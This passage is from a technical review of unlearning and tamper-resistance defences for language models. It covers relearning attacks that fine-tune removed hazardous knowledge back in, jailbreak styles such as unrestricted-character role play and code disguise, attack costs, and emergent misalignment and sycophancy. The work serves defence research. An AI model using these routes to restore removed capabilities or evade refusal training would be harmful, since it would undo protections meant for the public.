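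For the final comparison, Sondej and Yang trained the model to unlearn the answers to 112 biology and 165 computer-security questions from WMDP. The forget set contained three short sentences per question, with as little harmless wording as possible. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then retrained the model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. After this attack, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as that from the best earlier method on biology, and 30 times as large on computer security.

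The ratios are so large because the earlier methods barely lowered accuracy. A fall of 24 points, for example, is 80 times a fall of 0.3. The comparison favoured the earlier methods in one respect, since they could do thirty times as much damage as CIR before training stopped. Under CIR's 0.1% limit, none of them lowered accuracy by more than one point.

The strict limit matters because damage seems to predict how much an attacker can recover. Across 50 unlearning runs, retraining never raised accuracy above its level when the loss on harmless text passed 0.1%. Unlearning done before that point lasted, but retraining could usually reverse what came after. Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models or data.

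CIR requires the developer to list in advance every fact the model should forget. The attacker in these tests trains on some of the forgotten facts, but the forget set also contained the facts used for testing, so the tests don't measure how well CIR protects facts that the developer overlooked. Existing collections of hazardous text also consist mostly of harmless sentences. Sondej and Yang expect that covering biology and computer security properly would take orders of magnitude more facts, and experts to write them.

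Harmful tendencies are harder for CIR to remove than harmful knowledge. The steps for opening a Marlow 7 are rare in ordinary text, so CIR still targets them. But flattery and deceit are common, so CIR may treat the hidden states behind them as irrelevant and fail to target them.

### From CIR to RepSelect

RepSelect, the successor, makes some progress towards unlearning tendencies. Before unlearning, Sondej and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch so that the model displays the harmful behaviour. They calculate the unlearning update with the adapter attached, then discard the adapter. Without the adapter, the method lost 14 to 66% of its effect on three datasets about tendencies and real people, but almost none on WMDP, where the model already shows its knowledge.

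RepSelect drops the loss on hidden states and uses gradient ascent on the forget set. It adds up the resulting changes for each MLP, finds their 512 most prominent directions, and multiplies the part along each direction by

λ_min / λ_i,

where λ_i measures how prominent direction i is and λ_min is the smallest of the 512 values. If talk of locks is twenty times as prominent as the least prominent direction, the 20 in (20, 1) becomes 1. The method then changes the weights in a single step. Because that one update can be stored and rescaled, a developer can try several strengths without training again.

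The experiments cover Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five datasets on biology, computer security, facts about famous people, answers that encourage cruelty to animals, and sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing whatever they say). All methods had the same limit on how much they could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. The attacker fine-tuned the model for ten epochs on data separate from the test data, and each method was scored on its worst result. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect reduced the post-attack probability of the harmful answer by 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative did.

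This range combines results for knowledge and tendencies, which differ greatly. The table gives the average probability per token of the answer the method was meant to remove.

| Model and dataset | Original model | After RepSelect | After RepSelect and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal cruelty | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 |
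| Qwen 3.5 9B, animal cruelty | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 |

On biology, most of the reduction remained after the attack. On animal cruelty, both models gave the harmful answers more readily after the attack than the original models had before any fine-tuning. The method still has some effect there, since an undefended model presumably becomes worse under the same attack. Sondej and colleagues put the reduction there at about 13% per token.

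Sondej and colleagues point out that a 13% drop in probability per token compounds. Over an answer of 50 tokens, 0.87⁵⁰ leaves about 0.1% of the original probability. But this is the probability of one exact wording, which was already tiny, and a model can encourage cruelty in many other words. Counting how many of the model's own answers are harmful would be more informative. They did check freely written answers for overlap with the harmful text, and the results agreed with their other findings on forgetting.

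Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows how RepSelect works and confines his fine-tuning to the less prominent directions, where RepSelect makes its changes. He recovered less than an ordinary attacker in all four settings they tried. RepSelect wasn't always the best defence against this weaker attack on animal cruelty. On Qwen, RMU left a lower probability (0.048) than RepSelect (0.102).

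RepSelect was much stronger against an attacker who can't change the weights and instead puts five harmful examples in the prompt. On the biology questions, Llama's score was 0.001 after RepSelect, 0.294 after RMU and 0.517 without unlearning. All the main results use an earlier version of the method. Sondej and colleagues now recommend finding the shared directions in the retain set and dividing by the squares of the λ values, which did better in smaller experiments.

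### Dominant and minor directions

Xiao and colleagues asked why the shared directions recover so easily. They ranked the directions in Llama's hidden states from dominant to minor by how much the hidden states vary along them. Earlier unlearning methods mostly changed the dominant directions and left the minor ones almost unchanged. Retraining then reversed the changes along the dominant directions, often by more than 90%, but had much less effect on the minor ones.

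With a simplified, linear model of training, they derive a formula for how much of the change along a direction an attacker reverses:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T),

where σ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, the attacker has recovered 99% of the change along the first and 5% along the second.

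By this formula alone, minor directions only delay the attacker, who also reaches 99% along them after 5,000 steps. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attacker could never reliably rebuild these directions, because the gradients along them differ from example to example and cancel out. The experiments can't show whether the attacker would eventually succeed in attacks much longer than those tested.

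Minor Component Unlearning removes the average hidden state and the most dominant directions before it calculates an existing loss. For example, the RMU loss becomes ‖P(h) − c·u‖², where P(h) is what remains of the hidden state after the removal. CIR filters the gradients instead, so a developer can use both. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions after unlearning and then after retraining on the other 80% of the questions. Guessing would give 25%.

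| Method | Computer security | Biology | Historical years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
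| MLP breaking + minor components | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Targeting minor components alone lowers accuracy after the attack by only 0.7 to 3.8 points on the two hazardous subjects. CIR has a much larger effect. With MLP breaking, it lowers accuracy after the attack on biology from 58.8% to 29.7%, and the model's general exam score stays within a point of the original. These results are useful support for CIR because they come from a different team.

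Combining the two gives the strongest defence, and for biology it leaves the attacker close to guessing. On computer security, the attack recovers 18% of the lost accuracy, compared with 45% under CIR alone. Part of that difference is an artefact, because CIR alone had pushed accuracy down to 20.2% and random guessing is enough to bring it back to 25%. A fairer comparison is accuracy after the attack, which is 37.2% with CIR alone and 31.6% with the combination.

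To test whether the dominant directions matter, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead. Accuracy on computer security after the attack was then 36.9% and 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. On biology, the method did worse than CIR alone when it removed only two directions (36.7%) or left the average hidden state in place (35.4%).

### Tying harmful text to a safe target

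Another group of methods gives harmful hidden states a meaningful destination, as the request-to-refusal design would. HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, ties recognition of harm to refusal. Let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of a request and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the corresponding cosine for refusal, measured just after the request. For a harmful request, the loss is

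L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is the value that both cosines should reach. If m were 0.5 and the cosines were 0.6 and 0.1, the loss would be 0.4, all from the missing refusal. For a harmless request, the loss penalises any positive cosine. The method applies the same loss to the average hidden state of the first 32 tokens of the response, trains on written refusals, and keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

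Chua and colleagues calculate the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and recalculate them as the model changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, training acts on layers 25 to 28. The training reduced the average success rate across four kinds of jailbreak by a factor of 4.67 for Llama and 4.75 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

Their analysis shows that the defence needs both the refusal direction and the harm-recognition direction, because attacks differ in which they suppress. Asking the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed refusal but left recognition of harm intact. Rewording the request suppressed recognition, and disguising it as code suppressed both.

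The tests cover only attacks through prompts, and Chua and colleagues exclude attackers who fine-tune the model. HARC limits its effect to the harmfulness and refusal directions. This helps preserve the model's abilities, but it also means there is little reason to expect HARC to remove a harmful procedure. In the two-number example, it would raise the second number and leave the 5 unchanged.

Representation erasure-based preference optimization, or REPO, tries to erase the difference between toxic and harmless text. The training data pairs each prompt with a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small network, the discriminator, reads the hidden state of each token and guesses which kind of continuation it came from. The language model trains at the same time to make those guesses fail:

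L = α L_retain − (1 − α) L_discriminator

L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless continuations have moved from the original ones, and α sets the balance. The discriminator's loss is 0.105 when it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 when it can only guess.

Like the prediction head in Align-then-Unlearn, the discriminator detects traces that the model then learns to remove. But it outputs only a label, so it isn't a predictor in the JEPA sense.

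Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues apply the loss to the last layer before the model predicts the next token. If the hidden states of toxic and harmless continuations were identical there, the predictions would be too. On GPT-2 Small, an automated tool rated average toxicity on the toxic half of the dataset at 0.096 after REPO, 0.139 after negative preference optimisation and 0.153 after RMU.

They also ran relearning attacks on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones, and report that REPO resisted attacks that defeated other methods. Ten examples is far fewer than the thousands that Qi and colleagues used. The models were also small, with at most 2 billion parameters. Toxic language is a matter of style more than knowledge, so a model that REPO has stopped from swearing might still give harmful instructions.

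The third method changes how hidden states relate to one another. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) starts from 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions. The method uses these to score each action on ten moral categories, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. An action that people see as clearly harmful scores high on harm, and a killing scores higher than a slap. Two actions count as similar if their ten scores are similar.

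Representational similarity optimization (ReSO) uses a ranking loss to train the model so that its hidden states reproduce the similarities people see, without rewarding any particular answer. Suppose people see theft as more similar to fraud than to gift-giving, and the model's similarities for these two pairs are 0.8 and 0.3. In its simplest form, a ranking loss converts the difference of 0.5 into a probability of 0.62 that the order is right, which gives a loss of 0.47, and the loss falls as the difference grows.

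On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, ReSO lowered the success rate of attacks from 26.2% to 14.7% on Qwen3-8B and from 19.0% to 13.7% on the 32-billion-parameter version. Training on the same judgements with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one written answer to another, raised the success rate in every model tested. The model trained this way learned to state the right moral judgement, but the similarities between its hidden states hardly changed.

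Li and colleagues also trained a control model with the judgements shuffled among the actions. ReSO reduced attacks on Qwen3-8B by 11.5 points, while the control reduced them by 2.3, so most of the benefit depended on matching the right judgements to the right actions. This is evidence that a meaningful target can matter, at least for jailbreaks. However, the control still had some structure, because the researchers chose the training step at which its similarities best matched human ones.

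ReSO made the Qwen models somewhat more likely to refuse safe requests. On XSTest, the balance between refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones worsened by 4.6 points for the smallest model and 0.4 for the largest. The published tests cover jailbreaks, general ability and moral judgement but not relearning, so it is unknown whether the new similarities would survive an attacker's fine-tuning.

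### Blocking features during a provider's own fine-tuning

A provider that runs the training itself can constrain how hidden states change. BLOCK-EM does this to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic, such as bad financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Because it targets an unintended side effect, its tests don't involve an attacker trying to restore a suppressed behaviour.

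Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first look for the internal features responsible for misbehaviour. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compare the original model with a misaligned one and pick the features that changed most. They then narrow these to twenty by testing whether adding each feature to the original model causes misbehaviour and whether reversing it in the misaligned model stops the misbehaviour.

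During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same text. For a feature that is stronger in misaligned models, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is its value in the model under training and z₀ its value in the copy. If z₀ is 1, a value of 3 costs 4, while a value of 0.5 costs nothing. For features that are weaker in misaligned models, the penalty applies in the other direction. The total loss is the ordinary one plus λ times the sum of these penalties.

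The main experiments fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,900 examples for one epoch and apply the penalty at layer 20. After fine-tuning on financial advice without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

At a λ of 13,000, BLOCK-EM reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. The intended task was to give bad advice, so the method had to allow one kind of bad behaviour while blocking its spread. For all six subjects, BLOCK-EM used features found with financial advice alone. Penalising random features had little or no effect.

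When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty. To find out where in the model this happened, they took a model in which misalignment had returned and replaced its hidden states at layer 20 with the original model's as it wrote each answer. This removed the misalignment, so training had evidently used other directions at or before that layer that the twenty features didn't cover. They repeated the search and found more such features, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower during longer training.

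Applying the BLOCK-EM penalty at the last layer instead of in the middle made it much weaker, which is relevant to LLM-JEPA because LLM-JEPA computes its loss at the last layer. Freezing the layers after layer 20 during training reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no additional incoherence, but didn't stop misalignment from returning later. As with other defences that act during fine-tuning, an attacker who holds the weights can leave the penalty out.

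### The methods and their tests

The results in this table come from different models, data and attacks, so they don't show which method is best. Where a row gives three percentages or probabilities, they are for the original model, the model after unlearning and the model after relearning, in that order.

| Method | Target for hidden states | Predictor | Relearning test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
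| RMU | A fixed random vector | None | Held-out facts, by Xiao and colleagues | Computer security: 57.6%, 28.7%, 54.6% |
| Circuit breakers | At right angles to the original | None | Held-out facts, by Sondej and Yang | Little lasting reduction in accuracy |
| Representation noising | Random noise at many layers | None | Harmful questions and answers, by Qi and colleagues | Almost as harmful as the undefended model in the most successful runs at two learning rates |
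| CIR | MLP outputs at right angles to the original, sparing shared directions | None | Held-out facts | Reduced accuracy after the attack 80 times (biology) and 30 times (computer security) as much as the best earlier method |
| RepSelect | None; filters changes to the weights | None | Held-out facts and harmful answers | Llama, biology: 0.160, 0.017, 0.033; animal cruelty: 0.156, 0.128, 0.178 |
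| Minor Component Unlearning with MLP breaking and CIR | As for CIR, without the dominant directions | None | Held-out facts | Computer security: 57.6%, 25.9%, 31.6% |
| HARC | Harmfulness and refusal directions together | None | None; prompts only | Jailbreak success 4.67 times lower (Llama) and 4.75 times lower (Qwen) |
| REPO | Indistinguishable from harmless continuations | None; uses a discriminator | 10 toxic or 1,000 harmless examples | More resistant than earlier methods, according to its developers |
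| ReSO | Similarities that match human moral judgements | None | None; jailbreaks only | HarmBench attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 26.2% to 14.7% |
| BLOCK-EM | Selected features no more misaligned than in the original model | None | Longer fine-tuning on the same narrow data, with the penalty still on | 93% less emergent misalignment after one epoch; it returned with more training |

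## Whether aligned representations should resist retraining

The case for a JEPA objective as a defence against relearning rests on four premises:

1. The objective changes the hidden states that the model uses when it writes an answer.
2. This change affects the answer.
3. The change makes the harmful behaviour costly to restore, and doesn't merely store it in another form.
4. The cost is more than a realistic attacker can pay, while harmless fine-tuning still works.

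Experiments with predictive losses provide evidence on the first two. The evidence on the other two comes from different methods, some of them tested only on image classifiers.

### Changes to the hidden states used in generation

*DLLM-JEPA* found that a predictive loss can change hidden states throughout a model. It compared fine-tuned diffusion models with the originals on 100 Wikipedia passages. For each layer, it averaged the hidden states over a passage and calculated the drift, 1 − cos(h_original, h_fine-tuned). For example, if the drift after ordinary fine-tuning is 0.01, doubling it lowers the cosine from 0.99 to 0.98.

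After training on mathematics problems, the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter model drifted 1.36 times as far with the predictive loss as without it. Gentler training with a bigger difference between the two views gave a ratio of 3.60, but from a single run. A second model had a ratio of 1.28. At the 1.36 setting, the extra drift was greatest in the middle third of the layers. This is encouraging for a defender because BLOCK-EM's penalty also worked much better in the middle of the model than at the last layer. But the effect depended on the task. For search patterns and Python code, the ratios were 0.94 and 0.99, so the predictive loss moved the hidden states no further than ordinary fine-tuning.

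*Representation Without Reward* (Sengupta, 2026) tested 22 JEPA-inspired losses on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each supplemented the next-token loss while a LoRA adapter learned to write regular expressions. The losses acted on the hidden states of the answer itself, so the model certainly uses those states in generation. One family of losses straightens the path that hidden states follow through an answer. It reduced the average turn between steps from about 115 degrees to between 63 and 83, and raised the average cosine between two randomly chosen hidden states from about 0.1 to between 0.7 and 0.8. Three other losses, which spread hidden states out, lowered that cosine below 0.03.

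None of the 22 losses used paired texts and predictor tokens, as LLM-JEPA does. Training with predictor tokens could mostly change how the model processes those tokens, leaving its hidden states on ordinary prompts much the same. A developer can check for this before running any relearning attacks by comparing the trained model's hidden states with the original's on ordinary prompts, without predictor tokens.

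### From hidden states to answers

Large changes in hidden states had little effect on accuracy in Sengupta's audit. The table gives the percentage of regular expressions that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over three runs, for ordinary fine-tuning and six of the losses. TURK and SYNTH are two datasets of regular expressions also used to test LLM-JEPA.

| Extra loss | What it encourages | TURK | SYNTH |
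|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.67 | 88.93 |
| Semantic Tube Prediction | Hidden states that keep moving in one direction | 51.27 | 89.00 |
| Prompt-Local JFR | A smooth path, relative to the answers to similar prompts | 53.20 | 89.53 |
| SIGReg-State | Hidden states spread evenly in all directions | 51.40 | 89.80 |
| BYOL-LLM | One half of the answer predictable from the other | 51.27 | 88.93 |
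| I-JEPA-LLM | A hidden block of the answer predictable from the rest | 49.53 | 88.87 |
| Score matching | Hidden states distributed like random noise | 49.07 | 86.53 |

BYOL-LLM is the most relevant of these to the standard JEPA design, since it has a predictor, a stopped gradient and a slowly updated target. It gained 0.60 points on TURK and nothing on SYNTH. Ordinary fine-tuning on TURK varied by about 1.7 points from run to run, so that gain is well within the noise.

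Prompt-Local JFR had the largest gain, 2.53 points on TURK. A test that paired runs with the same random seed gave a p-value of 0.003, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the loss had no effect. But with 22 losses tested, a few are likely to look good by chance. The usual correction divides the significance threshold, here 0.10, by the number of tests.

Sengupta reports that no gain survives correction for multiple tests, but for this gain the result depends on how many tests are counted. Its p-value of 0.003 passes the threshold of 0.0045 for 22 tests, but fails the threshold of 0.0025 for the roughly 40 tests across both datasets. The paired test used only three pairs, and an unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.16. When Sengupta trained with the same loss again for another experiment, the gain was 2.00 points with a p-value of 0.09. A gain of about two points may be real,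 but three runs are too few to establish it.

Results from single runs can be much more misleading. A loss called VICReg gained 2.73 points in its first run, but its average gain over three runs was 0.40. *DLLM-JEPA* reports a gain of 18.7 points on mathematics problems in its main results, but ordinary fine-tuning had done unusually badly in that comparison. With the same aggressive training settings and three runs each, the average gains were between 2.6 and 3.0 points.

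Such large changes in hidden states may matter so little because they barely affect the next-token scores. For example, if every output vector in a toy model has zero as its second number, moving the hidden state from (5, 0) to (5, 3) changes no next-token score. Sengupta tested this explanation by modifying the losses that straighten the path to count only changes that would alter the next-token probabilities. The large changes in hidden states then disappeared, which suggests that they had mostly been in directions that barely affect the output. Accuracy was 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than with the original losses.

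Another loss, decoder-visible JEPA, acted directly on the next-token probabilities. Its training updates were the first in the study to point partly in the same direction as those of the next-token loss, but it gained only 0.93 points on TURK (p = 0.48). Sengupta then repeated the comparison with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and five runs per model. Accuracy was 48.76% with the extra loss and 48.72% without it on TURK, and 88.92% against 88.40% on SYNTH. Sengupta tested only decoder-visible JEPA this way, so the null result under full fine-tuning doesn't extend to the other 21 losses or to LLM-JEPA.

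Losses on hidden states can affect the output when a developer applies them in the wrong place. In Sengupta's experiments, every geometric loss at first reduced accuracy to 0% because it disturbed the hidden states from which the model predicts the end of an answer. Sengupta had to exempt the last two tokens of each answer. LLM-JEPA computes its loss from the last token of each view, so a developer who uses it as a defence should check that the model still ends its answers correctly.

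*DLLM-JEPA* found a similar gap between hidden states and behaviour when it measured forgetting, the rise in a model's loss on Wikipedia text after fine-tuning on something else. Larger changes to hidden states usually accompany more forgetting, with a correlation of 0.94 across ten ordinary fine-tuning runs. Adding the predictive loss reduced forgetting by 43 to 58%, even when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics, where its hidden states changed more than in ordinary fine-tuning. The correlation fell to 0.75, but with ten runs of each kind, that drop could be chance.

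Less forgetting helps a developer keep the model useful, but it could also weaken the defence, because the developer wants the model to forget how to open a Marlow 7. A loss that moves hidden states but leaves most of their function intact might preserve that procedure along with everything else. This is only a possibility, because the experiment included no harmful material.

These accuracy studies provide little direct evidence about safety. A model can write regular expressions as well as before and still refuse more harmful requests, and both HARC and ReSO reduced jailbreaks by acting on hidden states. The tests are also too small to detect the differences that matter for safety. With 500 test questions, halving a 1% rate of harmful answers would mean about two or three fewer of them. The studies do undermine the inference from a visible change in hidden states to a change in behaviour,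 so a developer who reports that the hidden states for harmful requests are now close to those for refusals still has to show that the model behaves differently.

A defender of the method can fairly reply that a predictive loss doesn't need to change the model's answers. In the request-to-refusal design, the loss is meant to reduce the 5 underneath the refusal, and success there might not affect the answers until someone attacks the model. But that makes accuracy and refusal rates nearly useless for judging the defence, so the case for it depends entirely on relearning tests.

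### Removal or redirection

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found in *From Dormant to Deleted* that an image classifier can give the right answers after unlearning and still retain almost everything it was meant to forget. They used small classifiers because they had enough compute to train one from scratch without the data to be forgotten, which showed them how a model that had never seen that data would behave.

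The main forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, chosen because they looked unlike most aeroplanes. Typical pictures would have been no use, since a classifier can recognise one it has never seen from having seen others. The model that had never seen the 500 pictures recognised slightly under half of them. Several unlearning methods, including a version of circuit breakers, reduced the original model's accuracy on them to about the same level.

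Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the retained pictures alone. The model trained from scratch stayed just under 50%, but the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. Since the attack included none of the 500 pictures, the unlearned models must have kept what they had learned from them. The same happened with atypical pictures from all ten classes, where the model trained from scratch scored far below 50%. Unfamiliar pictures of the same kinds restored somewhat less than the retained pictures, so an attacker benefits from having the original training data. Few people have a large language model's training data, though public text may overlap with it.

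What separated the methods that failed from those that held up better was how far they had moved the weights. The distance is

‖θ_original − θ_unlearned‖,

the square root of the summed squared changes to the weights. Circuit breakers had moved them only a little. Siddiqui and colleagues also mixed the weights of the two models in varying proportions and tested each mixture. For the vulnerable methods, accuracy stayed high all the way from the original model to the unlearned one. Between the original and the model trained from scratch, it collapsed.

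They therefore tried increasing the distance. The simplest method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the model by training it on the retained pictures. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone creates a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Another method trains on the retained pictures while rewarding distance from the original weights. Both methods produced models that resisted relearning much better than those from earlier methods, but had some of the lowest accuracy on new pictures. A third method, which makes an equal mixture of the two models perform badly, was less effective.

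However, distance can't be the whole explanation. If a developer reorders the units in one layer and rearranges the connecting weights to match, the network gives the same answers and is just as easy for an attacker to retrain, although its weights may be far from the originals. Random noise is different because it damages what the weights store, and the repair uses only data that the model is allowed to keep.

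Siddiqui and colleagues expect methods that act only on outputs or hidden states, without constraining the weights, to struggle against relearning. A JEPA objective is one such method. The coordinate-change argument also suggests it would struggle, since a model can satisfy the loss while storing the procedure in another form. But the prediction comes from work on small image classifiers. In language models, selective methods such as CIR removed knowledge fairly durably with little general damage, so durable removal may not require large changes to all the weights.

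Willingness to answer harmful questions can return in a similar way, and Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, traced part of its return to a single direction in the hidden states. They wanted to know whether harmless fine-tuning pulls a safe model back towards what it might have been before safety training. Since nobody had saved such a model, they built substitutes by training the original base model briefly on helpful conversations. The direction runs from the safe model to the substitute:

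v = average h_helpful − average h_safe.

Both averages use the hidden state at the end of the same harmful requests. In the two-number example, if the safe model produces (5, 4) and the substitute produces (5, 0), then v is (0, −4), which represents a loss of refusal.

Five fine-tuning runs on general instructions, mathematics problems and structured data all moved the model's hidden state in this direction. Its net movement along v was 29.5% of the total distance it travelled between saved checkpoints, compared with at most 6.8% in 95% of random comparisons. Most of the movement was therefore not along v, but movement along it was much greater than chance would explain.

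Poppi and Lukas then added a penalty, called a block, for moving along v during fine-tuning on harmless instructions. In separate runs they added a push, which rewards the same movement. After 100 training steps, they tested the models on 500 harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of replies that an automated classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Block | Push |
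|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.2 | 18.3 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8 | 24.6 | 5.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.4 | 15.7 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.2 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.8 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | 17.2 | 9.9 | 33.8 |

This is the most encouraging result here for protecting a model through its hidden states. The block reduced unsafe replies in all six models, and the loss on new instructions of the same kind hardly changed. The block also acts at the end of the request, where the request-to-refusal design would apply its predictive loss.

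The choice of direction made little difference on average, though. In a separate set of runs, Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along five random directions instead of v, and four of them also reduced unsafe replies. The average reduction over all five was 9.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for v. Nobody could tell beforehand which random directions would help, but their success is another reason to include random targets in any test of a JEPA defence.

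Mixing the model's own safe replies into the training data does not use hidden states, yet it reduced unsafe replies from 20.7% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.5% to 1.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B. It was less effective on the harder requests in HarmBench, where 29.0% of Llama's replies and 40.7% of Qwen's were still unsafe.

The block, which Poppi and Lukas describe as a diagnostic and not a safeguard, and the safe replies work only while the provider controls training, as with BLOCK-EM. A JEPA loss applied before release has the same limitation. It can move the representation of a harmful request towards refusal during safety training, but it stops acting once the developer releases the weights, while the pull away from refusal continues.

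PRISM, an unlearning method, divides the work between hidden states and weights. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, use hidden states to defend against jailbreaks, with the help of a probe, a small classifier that reads them. Against relearning, they smooth the loss around the unlearned weights, so that small changes to the weights have little effect. The general form of such a method is

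min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ),

where L is low when the model has forgotten the material, δ is a change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Training looks for weights at which even the most harmful small change leaves L low. An attacker who trains for long enough can move the weights further than ρ, so smoothing alone promises only a delay.

Yan and colleagues report better results than earlier methods against both kinds of attack, but *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* cautions that unlearning doesn't guarantee the deletion of all information. Their division of labour is a design choice and doesn't prove that a loss on hidden states is useless against relearning. But it is consistent with the results on image classifiers, where resistance depended on how the weights changed.

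The most promising defence is to copy this division. A developer could use direct matching to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then either add noise to the weights and repair the model on harmless data, or filter the weight changes as CIR does. This combination might well resist retraining, but the developer would need to compare it with the same noise or filtering without the predictive term, because the weight-space step alone could explain the resistance.

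### The attacker's budget

At the earlier estimate of about $200 for 10,000 fine-tuning steps, each step costs an attacker about two cents. *Deep Ignorance* reports that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps. If ordinary safety training failed after 50 steps and a JEPA objective made the model last for 500, that would be a tenfold improvement, but it would raise the cost of the attack only from about $1 to about $10.

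The best results come from never training the model on the harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* filtered out text about biology relevant to weapons and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest version removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 8% of the main training data. A weaker version also used a classifier to bring back some of the harmless documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

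The attack trained the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't increase their knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly stopped circuit breakers from working. The circuit-breaker result resembles the one with aeroplane pictures, but in a language model.

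Filtering has serious drawbacks too. It can't help a model that has already been trained, and it only prevents a model from learning particular knowledge. The tested models were weaker than leading models of their size. A filtered model can still use harmful information that someone puts in the prompt, such as a page from the Marlow manual.

Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can provide some of the benefit of filtering without starting over. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a method called UNDO, in which the developer unlearns the material with an existing method, adds noise to a copy of the model's weights, and trains the damaged copy to imitate the unlearned model. If the unlearned model never describes the Marlow procedure, the copy has little from which to relearn it. More noise removes more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair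 then takes more computation. On small synthetic tasks, the strongest version was as robust as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80% of the computation.

LLM-JEPA only doubles the compute needed for a fine-tuning run, which is trivial by comparison, so a defender could accept much weaker protection. Even a modest delay might stop a casual user who runs a free script for a few minutes. It would do little against someone determined to get the procedure, or once anyone shares a retrained copy.

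Hidden-state methods might make up for a weakness in filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use harmful information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breakers help to prevent this, so a developer could filter the training data and then apply a loss on hidden states. A JEPA objective might serve as that loss, though nobody has tried this. Even filtering combined with circuit breakers failed when attackers fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the information in the prompt.

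Harmless fine-tuning also has to keep working. The gains that Huang and colleagues reported suggest that a model can learn ordinary tasks with the predictive loss switched on. But a customer who adapts a defended model would usually train without that loss, on a model whose hidden states the developer has deliberately rearranged. The most resistant image classifiers had low accuracy, which suggests that this rearrangement may reduce performance.

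It is also possible that a defence doesn't need a loss on hidden states at all. JensUn, a method from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), acts only on the model's output probabilities. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities p and q differ:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2.

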